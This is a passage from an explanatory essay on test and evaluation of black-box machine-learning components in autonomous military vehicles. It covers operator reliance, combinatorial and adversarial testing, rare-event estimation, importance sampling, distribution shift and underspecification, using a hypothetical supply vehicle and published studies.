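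A medical chatbot is a decision aid, not an autonomous system. The vehicle's operators would also be trained soldiers who use the same system every day, so the size of the losses in the medical study is weak evidence of how large theirs would be. But information can be lost in the same ways. An operator may not realise that the software needs to know about last night's rain, or may pick the wrong one of three suggested detours. The study is most relevant to software agents that take instructions from untrained users, who must also decide which details to mention. It is much less relevant to whether a person watching a machine will notice that it has gone wrong.

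### Misplaced trust

People who use an opaque component must judge for themselves when to believe it. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. Controllers who repeatedly cannot understand its recommendations in the time available may start ignoring them, even when they are right, or may accept them without understanding them.

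Professional training does not necessarily prevent people from relying on a model when they shouldn't. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions with a model's help, without knowing that some of its answers or citations were wrong. As the title indicates, the model made them more accurate overall but also led them to rely on it when they should not have.

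To measure misplaced trust, testers need to know how often operators accept the component's correct output and how often they accept its errors. The overall acceptance rate doesn't separate the two. Suppose the camera component classifies 100 stretches of track as clear or blocked and gets 90 right. One operator overrules it on exactly the ten it got wrong, and so makes 100 correct decisions. A second operator overrules it on ten stretches picked at random, which on average reverses nine correct classifications and one wrong one, leaving 82 correct decisions. Both operators accept 90 per cent of the output. A third operator who accepts everything makes 90 correct decisions, more than the second.

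*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants from the same pool used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI system that was 73 per cent accurate on each. On fake hotel reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent accurate with the AI, which would have done better by itself. On photographs of birds, they were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent accurate with the AI. The team results differed by 21 percentage points even though the AI was equally accurate on both tasks. The paper suggests that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

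This pattern appeared across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's models existed. The effects are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Adding the AI improved results when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but adding people made results worse when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

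The average does not reliably predict how any particular team will perform, because the results varied much more than chance would explain. Most of the experiments were also done in laboratories, and in over 95 per cent of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The vehicle's operator has a different job, because the vehicle keeps driving unless the operator intervenes.

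Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that these experiments gave people too little chance to learn. They re-analysed the same 74 papers and found that a typical study had one session of about 30 trials, and participants neither practised nor were told the right answers. Only ten studies had conditions that gave participants the correct answer after each case. In those conditions, people working with AI did slightly better than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = 0.12). They did slightly worse in the remaining conditions (g = −0.17), although neither figure is clearly different from zero.

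The difference between studies with and without feedback was larger when the AI also explained its output. With explanations but no feedback, g was −0.31, and with both it was 0.30. A plausible reading is that explanations make an opaque component seem more trustworthy than it is unless people can check how often it is right. But no study tested the effect of feedback by giving it to only some participants, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The interval for feedback and explanations together also includes zero.

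If Berger and colleagues are right, a test result depends on how much the operators learn during the test, so that amount should match what they would learn in service. Operators of the supply vehicle get incomplete feedback. They find out when it hits a rock, but if they accept a warning and take a detour, nobody learns whether the track was blocked. Test staff, who placed the obstacles, could tell them after every trial. The operators would then learn to judge the component faster than they would on real trips, and the test would overstate how well later operators perform.

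### The operator as fallback

To find out how well its operators make up for the camera component's errors, an army could stage a trip for each of 25 operators on which the component wrongly reports a blocked track as clear. Suppose that 20 of them stop the vehicle in time. (These figures, like all those for the vehicle, are illustrative.) The best estimate is that operators catch 80 per cent of such errors, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 59 to 93 per cent, so they may miss as few as 7 per cent or as many as 41 per cent. If the component is known to fail once in 1,000 decisions, an error gets past the operator between once in 15,000 and once in 2,500 decisions.

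This uncertainty matters if the army uses the operators to justify a shorter test of the component. The army wants fewer than 1 in 1,000 decisions to end in an uncorrected error. If it assumes that operators catch 80 per cent of errors, the component can fail once in 200 decisions, and showing that takes 598 trials without a failure instead of 2,995. But if operators catch only 59 per cent, the lower end of the interval, such a component would produce an uncorrected error about once in 490 decisions, twice the rate the army allows. If the army made the more cautious assumption of 59 per cent, the component could fail only once in about 407 decisions, and showing that would take 1,218 trials without a failure.

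Testing more operators narrows the interval slowly. If 80 out of 100 caught the error, the share missed would be between 13 and 29 per cent, still a factor of more than two. Giving each of the 25 operators ten trials would be cheaper, but it would not provide as much information as 250 separate operators, because an attentive person tends to be attentive every time. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by

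1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of trials per person and ρ measures how similar one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). With ten trials each and a ρ of 0.3, the 250 trials are worth about 68 independent ones.

Repeated trials also change the people taking part. If a component makes 50 decisions per trip and fails once in 1,000 decisions, an operator who makes two trips a day has one failure to catch every ten days on average. In the test, there is one on every trip. After the first, operators know what to look for and expect another, so they will probably catch more failures than they would in normal use, after days without one. Attention can lapse even when watching is a person's only job, as it did when a safety driver looked away from the road before the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona.

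Such complacency could cancel out an improvement in the component. Suppose that operators catch 80 per cent of the errors of a component that fails once in 1,000 decisions. One error in 5,000 decisions then gets past them. The supplier halves the component's error rate to one in 2,000, but the operators come to trust it and catch only half of its errors. Now one error in 4,000 decisions gets past them, so the system is less safe even though the component is better. A test of the component alone would show only the improvement. Testers would have to measure the operators' performance again once the operators were used to the new version.

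The calculations also assume that the staged errors are like the real ones. The operator watches the same camera feed as the component, so fog that hides a rock from the component may also hide it from the operator. If operators catch 80 per cent of errors in clear weather but only 40 per cent in fog, and half of the component's real errors happen in fog, they catch 60 per cent overall. Twice as many errors then get through as a clear-weather test would suggest. As in the recovery tests, testers would first have to collect real errors to know what to stage, and each error takes about 1,000 decisions to collect.

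### Measuring the team

Testers can avoid some of these assumptions by measuring the operator and the vehicle together. The simplest measure is how many trips succeed, but it does not explain why the others failed. The Department of Defense recommends also measuring whether operators understand the current situation and can anticipate what will happen next, whether it is clear who is in control, and whether the operator and the system share information in time. The department considers user opinion questionnaires insufficient on their own.

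What to measure depends on the operator's role. If a person must approve each action, the Department advises testers to focus on whether the interface supports an informed decision. If the person only supervises, as the vehicle's operator does, it advises them to check whether the system detects anomalies and raises an alert, and whether the person responds effectively. The Department also recommends testing people under different levels of stress, workload and fatigue. To find out what combining the component with its operators adds, the army would also need results for each alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues required of the studies they included.

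Testing with human operators is expensive. The component can process recorded footage overnight, but testing 100 operators takes 100 people away from other work, and each can be tested as a new user only once. The Department expects a significant investment in specialised staff and facilities. It also cautions that the methods assume people respond predictably, both in the test and outside it, which may not be true under stress. The army could reduce the cost by using a simulator, but operators who know no real vehicle is at risk may behave differently.

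Analysts can find some problems before anyone runs a trial. Larwood and colleagues propose diagramming every exchange between the person and the machine and asking how each could fail. For the supply vehicle, analysts might ask what the operator will do if a warning flickers on and off as the light changes. The Department describes a similar analysis before flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. Although the aircraft had already been through the required safety processes, the analysts found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures. One finding was that the procedures for handing control between the human and the software were sometimes ambiguous. Testers can use an analysis like this to choose which failures to stage, but they still need trials with people to estimate how often those failures occur.

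The Department of Defense names human interfaces as one of its six conditions, but none of the ten methods it lists for black-box components measures how well people and machines perform together. Its section on team measures does not include black-box components among the challenges those measures address. One of the ten methods, live, virtual and constructive testing, combines real equipment with simulators and computer-generated forces. It can include operators but does not specify what to measure. A test team could therefore apply all ten methods to the supply vehicle and still not know how often its operators miss the camera component's errors.

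## Highly variable inputs

Highly variable and complicated inputs are the third condition on the Department of Defense's list. The track that the operator and the camera component both monitor looks different depending on the light, the weather, the season and whatever is in the way. The guidebook lists more than 20 factors that can matter, such as sun angle, snow, vegetation and wildlife, and estimates that an autonomous system could easily encounter billions or trillions of combinations of them. A test team can test only a tiny share of these combinations.

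### Testing pairs instead of every combination

If the army describes each situation by ten factors with four levels each, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one simulated test a minute, running them all would take two years. With 15 factors there are more than a billion combinations, and with 20 more than a trillion.

Combinatorial testing reduces this number by covering every pair of levels, or every triple, instead of every full combination. The table shows this for three factors with two levels each. There are eight full combinations, but four tests cover every pair.

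| Test | Light | Track | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Rock |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Person |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Person |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Rock |

Suppose tests vary the light (day or night), the track (dry or wet) and whether a person is present. Four tests can cover every pair of these conditions without including a person on a wet track at night. A component that overlooked people only in that situation would pass all four.

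The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. The army's ten factors form 45 pairs, each with 16 combinations of levels, so there are 720 pairs of levels to cover. One test covers 45 of them, and 28 well-chosen tests cover them all. There are 7,680 triples of levels. Covering those takes at least 64 tests, and 569 well-chosen tests are enough. A randomly chosen test covers, on average, 1/64 of the triples still uncovered, so some test must cover at least that many. Choosing the best remaining test each time therefore leaves at most 7,680 × (63/64)ⁿ triples uncovered after n tests, which is less than 1 when n = 569.

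Testers can apply the same idea to tests they have already run. Kuhn gives an example in which four tests of four two-level factors cover 19 of the 24 possible pairs, or 79 per cent. The five missing pairs are obvious candidates for the next tests.

### Do a few factors explain most failures?

Covering pairs or triples is a good strategy if failures depend on only a few factors at once, as they usually do in conventional software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that one or two parameters caused most of the failures it examined and that progressively fewer involved three or more, a pattern it calls the interaction rule. In a set of 109 medical-device recalls, for example, testing all pairs would have exposed 97 per cent of the flaws. The archived NIST page *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* gives a maximum of four to six factors across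 six studies, though it describes the data as "certainly not conclusive".

On this basis, NIST calls testing all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", within reason. Six-way coverage of the army's ten factors would take at least 4,096 tests. Dark Reading's *NIST Offers Improved Software Testing* reports NIST's claim that combinatorial test sets found as many faults as exhaustive test sets 20 to 700 times their size.

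A likely reason for the rule is that programmers write branches that check only a few conditions at a time, so only those few conditions are needed to trigger a fault inside a branch. A neural network has hardly any branches, and every part of an image can affect its output. The rule may still hold for some networks, but the usual explanation doesn't apply. Kuhn cites accidents in which a camera missed a white truck against a bright sky, which involves two factors. In others, sensors missed pedestrians because of rain, the sun's direction and the angle of the car, which involves at least three. These numbers fit the rule, but people counted the factors afterwards from what they could see in the scene, and the failures may have depended on others as well.

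Wan and Wang (2026), in *M³-Test*, measured how well pair coverage works for models that answer questions about photographs. They altered each photograph in five ways, such as blurring it, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each alteration had four strengths, which gave 40 single changes and 400 combinations of an image change with a text change. They tested four models on 1,500 questions with all of these changes. For each of two Qwen models, they then selected the questions that the model had answered correctly in the original version and after each of the 40 single changes. Fewer than 0.6 per cent of the answers to the combined versions of these questions were wrong, but 26 to 29 per cent of the questions had at least one wrong answer.

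Wan and Wang described each combination by four factors: the image change, its strength, the text change and its strength. The smallest test set that covers every pair of factor levels has 25 combinations. On average, such sets found only 53 to 57 per cent of the affected questions. About 90 per cent of the errors recurred when Wan and Wang ran the same inputs again, so most were genuine.

This result depends on how Wan and Wang defined the factors. They could instead have treated the 20 altered images as levels of one factor and the 20 altered questions as levels of another. Each of the 400 combinations would then be a pair, so covering all pairs would mean testing every combination and would find every failure. The army has the same choice when it divides a scene into factors. Its engineers could use the code of conventional software to help them choose, but they have no comparable guide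 for the camera component.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for average accuracy. If three changes acted independently and a model kept 90, 80 and 70 per cent accuracy under each, it should keep 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 per cent, under all three. Because changes often interact, Arif and colleagues trained a second model to predict accuracy under three or four changes from tests with one or two. Across five tasks, including recognising traffic signs and detecting objects in street scenes, its predictions for whole regions of the test space were off by less than 7 per cent in aggregate, and the method needed 60 to 80 per cent fewer runs of the tested model. The largest error in the region where all three changes were severe was about 11 percentage points.

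The two studies are compatible because average accuracy can be predictable even when nobody can predict which inputs will cause failures. A prediction within a few percentage points may be good enough for choosing between two camera components, but it isn't precise enough to show that a component gets fewer than 1 in 1,000 decisions wrong.

### Sensitivity to small changes

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that combinatorial testing also requires continuous factors to be divided into a finite number of levels. The army might call any sun angle below 15 degrees "low" and test at 10. If the component fails at 7 degrees, the tests cover the "low" level but miss the failure.

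The more sensitive a component is to its inputs, the narrower the range of inputs that one test can safely represent. If each test result holds across a tenth of every factor's range, covering all combinations of ten factors takes 10¹⁰ tests. If each result holds across only a twentieth of the range, it takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many. Engineers have to measure this sensitivity when a component is opaque, and recent measurements on robots show that it can be high.

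*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models, which use camera images and a written instruction to control a robot arm. Each model attempted simulated household tasks under the original conditions and then with one kind of change at a time. The table gives the success rates of four of the models, in per cent.

| Model | Original | Camera moved | Arm starts in a different pose | Lighting changed | Background changed |
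|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 73.0 | 67.7 |

The model with the lowest score on the standard test did best when the camera moved, so that test was a poor guide even for choosing a model. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which is debatable. Some turned the camera by only 2 to 10 degrees, but others moved it up to twice its original distance away or up to 75 degrees around the scene. The results are strong evidence that these models fail outside the standard test's conditions, but weaker evidence that a barely visible change is enough to make them fail.

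OpenVLA-OFT was also tested with pairs of changes in 2,000 trials. Its success rate under two changes was consistently lower than their separate effects would predict if they were independent. Testing each factor alone would therefore have overestimated how well the model copes when conditions change together.

Low sensitivity to rewording can also be misleading, because it doesn't always mean that a model understands language well. Rewording the instructions had little effect on some models, but OpenVLA-OFT passed this test largely because it was ignoring the words. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, it did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the original task, success fell almost to zero, and the model tended to carry out the original task. In *Leap-VLA* (2026), a newer robot controller also typically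 failed on altered tasks by repeating the behaviour it had learned for the original ones.

Other models react strongly to wording. *RobustVLA* (2025) reports that the baseline models it tested on a real robot were highly sensitive to synonyms and word order, and that small movement errors led to large failures later. A tester therefore can't assume that a weakness, or its absence, carries over from one learned component to another.

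The most recent figures are only a little better. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), which covers seven such models, AVA-VLA's success rate fell from 95 to 50 per cent under a mixture of changes, and CogACT's fell from 94 to 58 per cent. Hiding part of the view reduced success the most, to about a third of its original level on average. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports a similar problem with a real robot, which succeeded at a task with a headphone stand in only 5 of 30 attempts when the camera was in a new position. A training method meant to fix this raised the number to 14. With so few attempts, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at about 7 to 34 per cent without the method and 30 to 64 per cent with it.

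### Changes chosen by an attacker

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered deliberately to make a component fail. It can be much more effective than random noise of the same size. Consider a simplified component that adds up a million brightness values from an image, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, and reports an obstacle if the total is high enough. Random noise might raise or lower every value by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the effects cancel, and the total typically changes by

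√1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.01.

An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can instead choose each change so that all the effects add up:

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10.

Each value changes by no more than it did under the noise, but the total changes 1,000 times as much. A neural network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but it often behaves much like one when its inputs change very slightly. An attacker who cannot see the weights can sometimes estimate useful changes by querying the component repeatedly, or can develop them on a similar model.

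A failure-free test puts an upper bound only on how often failing inputs occur in ordinary use, but an attacker who has found such an input can present it every time. The supply vehicle could complete 2,995 independent trials without a failure and still stop whenever someone puts a certain pattern beside the track. The Department of Defense lists this kind of manipulation among the risks of black-box components, and its methods include adversarial testing, in which testers act as attackers. If their attacks fail, an attack they did not find could still work.

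### Situations nobody has recorded

Some failures will involve situations missing from the army's list of factors. In driving, a few types of event make up most encounters and a very large number of rare types make up the rest, a pattern engineers call a long tail. Testers can estimate how often new types will turn up, even though they cannot list them in advance.

The method is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Imagine that the army has logged 10,000 encounters on its tracks and sorted them by type, and that 120 of them are of types that occur only once in the log. The estimated probability that the next encounter will be of an unseen type is

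120 / 10,000 = 1.2 per cent.

Of the 10,000 encounters in the log, 120 are the only one of their type. Each of those would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999. The next encounter relates to the existing log in much the same way, so the chance that its type will be new is about 120 in 10,000, or 1.2%.

The component may handle unseen types correctly, but the log contains no evidence about whether it will. If it makes one decision per encounter and the army requires fewer than 1 error in 1,000 decisions, it must decide correctly in more than 11 out of 12 encounters with unseen types, even if it makes no errors on familiar ones.

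How much further logging would help the army depends on how rare the unseen types are. If there are 326 rare types, each making up 1 in 10,000 encounters, a log of 10,000 encounters would have about 120 types that occur once. After 100,000 encounters, almost every type would have appeared. If there are instead about 12,100 rare types, each making up 1 in a million encounters, the first 10,000 encounters would also have about 120 types that occur once. But after 100,000 encounters, unseen types would still make up 1.1 per cent of encounters. The army can tell these cases apart by counting the types that occur exactly twice in the first 10,000 encounters. It should find about 60 in the first case and probably none or one in the second. In both cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the original estimate is no wider than about 0.9 to 1.5 per cent.

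The estimate assumes that encounters are independent and come from the conditions of future use, so a log from one summer is a poor guide to winter. It also depends on how analysts define the types. If they count sheep and goats separately, more types will occur only once and the estimate will rise. Ideally, analysts would group encounters that the component treats alike, but they can't reliably tell which ones those are without knowing how the component works. For example, they might group a white tarpaulin with other tarpaulins when the component responds to it as if it were snow.

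### Searching for failures

Random testing seldom triggers rare failures, so testers also search for them in simulation. They describe each scenario with numbers, such as the sun's angle and the position of an obstacle, and set a realistic range for each number. They also choose a score for how close a run came to failure, such as the smallest distance between the vehicle and the obstacle. A search program runs an initial set of scenarios spread across those ranges, creates new ones by varying those with the worst scores, and repeats until it runs out of time. Testers then check the worst cases, on a real track if possible.

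Testers use boundary testing to look for the conditions at which behaviour changes from acceptable to unacceptable. If the camera component detects a rock when the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon but misses it at 6 degrees, they try 18 degrees. They keep halving the interval in which the result changes, and after five tests they have located the boundary to within 0.75 degrees. The Department of Defense recommends using these results to decide where to test the real system, and notes that the method works even when nobody fully understands the AI.

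Halving the interval will find one boundary, but there may be others. The component could also miss the rock between 20 and 22 degrees, and a tester who assumes that lower sun is always harder would not look there. Wan and Wang found that this kind of assumption can be wrong. Of the questions that passed all the single changes and all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 11 to 14 per cent failed at some weaker combination. This is partly because their program generated each strength separately, so a stronger text change could alter different letters than a weaker one. Real conditions are similar, because heavier rain does not put the same drops on the lens as lighter rain.

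Testers can search more efficiently by using results from other models. Wan and Wang ranked the 400 combinations by how often three models had failed on them, then tested the fourth model on new images in that order. For the Qwen models, 25 tests per question found about 80 per cent of the affected questions, compared with 65 to 68 per cent when they started with the strongest changes. The army could likewise rank its scenarios by how often earlier camera components had failed on them. The reduction in testing would depend on the army already having those results, since Wan and Wang needed at least 327,000 model runs to collect theirs.

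None of these searches gives a failure rate. If a search finds 40 failures in one component and five in another, the 40 may all be versions of a situation that arises once a year. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because it may have missed a narrow range of inputs that cause them. To estimate a failure rate, testers need to know how likely each tested scenario is in real use.

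### Importance sampling

Importance sampling uses those likelihoods to correct for testing rare situations more often than they occur. Suppose an animal runs in front of the supply vehicle on 1 in 10,000 trips. The testers put an animal in half of their simulated trips, so they see this situation 5,000 times as often as drivers do. They give each simulated trip a weight equal to its real probability divided by its simulated probability. For a trip with an animal, the weight is 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002.

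In 1,000 simulated trips, about 500 have an animal. If the vehicle fails on 50 of these and on none of the others, the estimated failure rate is

(50 × 0.0002) / 1,000 = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000 trips. This matches a direct calculation, in which an animal appears on 1 in 10,000 trips and the vehicle fails on a tenth of those. Without importance sampling, the testers would have needed about five million simulated trips to see 50 such failures.

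The estimate is precise only for the danger that the testers chose to make common. The 500 trips without an animal can only support an upper limit of about 1 in 170 on the failure rate in ordinary conditions. A component that failed on 1 in 1,000 ordinary trips would have a 61 per cent chance of completing all 500 without failing, and its true failure rate would be about 100 times the estimate. Testers also need a fair idea of where the component fails before they can choose which situations to make common. An automated search can give them some of this information, but they should also keep many ordinary trips in the test.

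Real traffic adds another difficulty because other road users make many choices during a trip, and the trip's weight is the product of the ratios for all those choices. With 50 choices, each with a ratio of 0.9 or 1.1, the weight can range from 0.005 to 117, and a few heavily weighted trips can dominate the result.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues presented a way to limit this problem. They modelled traffic from records of ordinary driving and trained simulated vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at moments when these could matter. The vehicles behaved normally the rest of the time, which left the weight unchanged. The training also left out uneventful moments, which would have swamped the few informative ones. The team then drove a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks while its software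 responded to the simulated vehicles as if they were there. They reported that the method estimated safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic.

### How far to trust the simulator

Automated search and importance sampling both depend on the simulator being accurate. If it draws rocks unrealistically, a search may report failures that would never happen on a real track. Testers can discover this by repeating the worst cases with real rocks. They are much less likely to notice if simulated rocks are easier to see than real ones, because the search may then find no failures, leaving them no reason to check.

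With importance sampling, errors in the model of the inputs lead to errors in the estimated failure rate. If the model assumes that animals appear on 1 in 10,000 trips but they appear on 1 in 2,000, the true rate of failures involving animals is five times the estimate. The estimate is also too low if the simulated animals are easier to detect than real ones. Running more simulations makes the estimate look more certain without correcting it.

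On a track, testers can check the simulator's estimate that the vehicle fails on about a tenth of the trips on which an animal appears, though they could never confirm a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 trips that way. If a dummy animal crosses the track in 100 trials and the vehicle fails in ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 5 to 18 per cent. This is consistent with the simulator, but the real risk from animals could still be nearly twice the simulated one. The trials also cover only that dummy, in the weather on those days.

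Some newer simulators use a world model, a learned model that generates the next scene in response to what the vehicle does. *WM-Cov* (2026) proposes a measure of test adequacy for these simulators. It counts how many categories of driving conditions, interaction, risk, behaviour and failure the tests cover, and adds a score for selected pairs of categories. It also classifies whether each simulated outcome is admissible as test evidence, because a learned simulator can produce physically wrong scenes and testers usually can't inspect the model to find out why. An army that tested its camera component this way would have to evaluate the simulator as a second black box, and would need real footage from the tracks to do so.

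## Training data that do not match the field

The photographs used to train the camera component, like simulated scenes, must resemble the real tracks. Inadequate training data are the fourth condition on the Department of Defense's list. They are a serious problem because the training data are, in effect, the component's specification. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a model as a "learned specification derived from data" that can behave incorrectly even when the code is correct.

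Suppose the army's contract requires the camera component to recognise obstacles by day and by night, but the supplier trained it only on photographs taken in daylight. A reviewer could notice that a written specification left out night driving, but nobody can review 200,000 photographs that way. A simple count won't expose the gap either, unless someone recorded when each photograph was taken.

Assumptions about where a system will operate often remain implicit in the choice of training data, according to *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025), which cites surveys showing that engineers still have no settled way to specify such data. The Department of Defense recommends data cards, which record where the data came from, when and why they were collected, and how developers altered them. A data card could record that every photograph was taken in July, but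 it is less likely to record a property that nobody thought relevant, such as the spectrum of a camera's infrared light. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a model for recognising British mammals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, warns that the model will probably need further training for cameras with unfamiliar infrared characteristics.

### Test sets with the same gap

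Developers commonly set aside 10 to 30 per cent of a dataset for testing. The Department advises checking that the parts are statistically similar, which makes the test a fair measure of what the model has learned from its data. But if the training photographs include hardly any night scenes, so will the test photographs. The Department also wants the parts to represent real use, but dividing a dataset cannot add scenes it lacks.

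Suppose the supplier's test set has 4,950 day photographs, of which the component classifies 99.5 per cent correctly, and 50 night photographs, of which it classifies 70 per cent correctly. (These figures are illustrative.) It makes about 25 errors by day and 15 by night, so its overall score is 99.2 per cent. The army, however, does half its driving at night. The accuracy it should expect is

0.5 × 99.5% + 0.5 × 70% = 84.75%.

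The error rate in the field is about 19 times the rate in the test, even though the component's separate error rates for day and night are the same as in the test. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data used to train or test a component and the data it receives in use.

The army can correct the score with weights, as in importance sampling, by dividing each group's share of field conditions by its share of the test set. Each day photograph gets a weight, w, of 0.5 / 0.99, or about 0.505, and each night photograph gets 0.5 / 0.01, or 50. The corrected score then depends heavily on a few photographs. The effective sample size estimates how many photographs drawn directly from the field would be equally informative:

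effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw² = 5,000² / (4,950 × 0.505² + 50 × 50²) ≈ 198.

Adding 50 night photographs would raise the effective sample size from 198 to 392, while adding a million day photographs would raise it only to about 200. Even 198 is too high, because the formula assumes that results vary equally in both groups. Night results vary more, and a direct calculation gives about 123. With 35 correct answers out of 50, the 95 per cent confidence interval for night accuracy runs from about 55 to 82 per cent, so accuracy in the field could be from about 77 to 91 per cent.

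The correction works only if someone has recorded which photographs show night scenes and knows how much of the driving will be at night. It also needs some night photographs, because without them the test contains no information about night driving and calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero.

Real cameras produce the same mismatch. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) compares wildlife models adapted to individual cameras with an unadapted general model. At six cameras, the adapted model did more than 10 per cent worse. The study traced all six losses to a severe difference between the training and test images. For example, a camera's training images might be taken mostly during the day and its test images mostly at night.

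### Shortcuts

A model can also fail in the field because it has learned a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answers on the training data but relies on something other than what the designers intended. The vehicle that brakes for a certain shade of red is an example. The table compares its rule with the intended one, which is simplified here to braking for the sign's shape.

| Object | Rule based on colour | Rule based on shape | In the training and test photographs? |
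|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | Stop | Stop | Yes |
| Green hedge | Drive on | Drive on | Yes |
| Red advertising board | Stop | Drive on | No |
| Faded stop sign | Drive on | Stop | No |

The two rules agree on every photograph in the collection, so they get the same score no matter how many of those photographs the testers use. On the road, the vehicle with the colour rule brakes unnecessarily for advertisements. More seriously, it drives past faded stop signs, which could kill someone.

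Sometimes the data favour the shortcut. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous, so the ink was useful information, and a network that ignored it would probably have scored worse. In the stop-sign example, by contrast, colour and shape are equally useful in training, so the data give no reason to prefer the right one.

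A tester who suspects a shortcut can check for it by changing one feature at a time, such as repainting a stop sign blue. Knowing which features to suspect is much harder without looking inside the component. Researchers who work with wildlife cameras have suspected for years that their models rely on backgrounds, but *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) still presents this only as the presumed explanation for why models do badly at new sites.

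### Equal scores, different behaviour

If several rules fit the training data equally well, chance may decide which one a network learns. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source. To find out how differently such models behave on data from other sources, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on the same photographs with the same settings. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determines the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting values.

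On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's standard score barely predicted how well it handled altered images. A supplier that trained 50 copies and delivered the one with the best standard score would be choosing almost at random for performance on altered images.

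Even so, pixelation lowered the average copy's score by 56 points, far more than the differences between copies. Those differences also depended on the kind of change, and were only about twice as large as on the standard test when the photographs showed objects in unfamiliar settings and positions. For these classifiers, a tester would have learned more from testing one copy on images that matched the field than from testing 50 copies on images that did not.

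In the same study, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network designed for real medical use, to detect diabetic eye disease. They tested the copies on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' results varied more on these images than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images did not easily explain the difference. Two copies had nearly identical calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy, on the four familiar camera types but markedly different calibration on the fifth.

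Later work suggests that training many copies of a model and keeping the most robust one is unreliable. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often one could prove that small changes to an image would not alter a model's answer. The correlation between copies' results on two test sets was at least 0.97 for models that classify handwritten digits, but as low as 0.31 for models that detect frost in images of Mars, so a copy that did well on the first set could easily be average on the second. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to show that differences between seeds also mean more evidence is needed to claim that one medical-imaging model is better than another. An army comparing two suppliers' camera components has the same problem, since a small difference in scores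 may be due to the seeds.

### Military trials

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program for recognising targets. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data but was 90 per cent confident in its answers, and he blamed the training data.

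The 90 per cent is the program's confidence, not its accuracy before the change. Defense One gives no figure for that earlier accuracy and reports only that the program had performed well under perfect conditions. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is unclear from the trial which of them caused the failures. Simpson's figures were spoken estimates with no stated sample size. If they are roughly right, the program's confidence was useless as a warning. An operator who reviewed only the answers with less than 80 per cent confidence might have seen very few of the errors.

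*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens et al., 2026) tested eight families of object detectors trained on civilian images. The test data were 3,316 frames of military footage, filmed from the air at a site in France and from the ground at one in Norway. The footage had never been public, so no developer could have trained on it. The study made the task easier by counting both cars and tanks as "vehicles".

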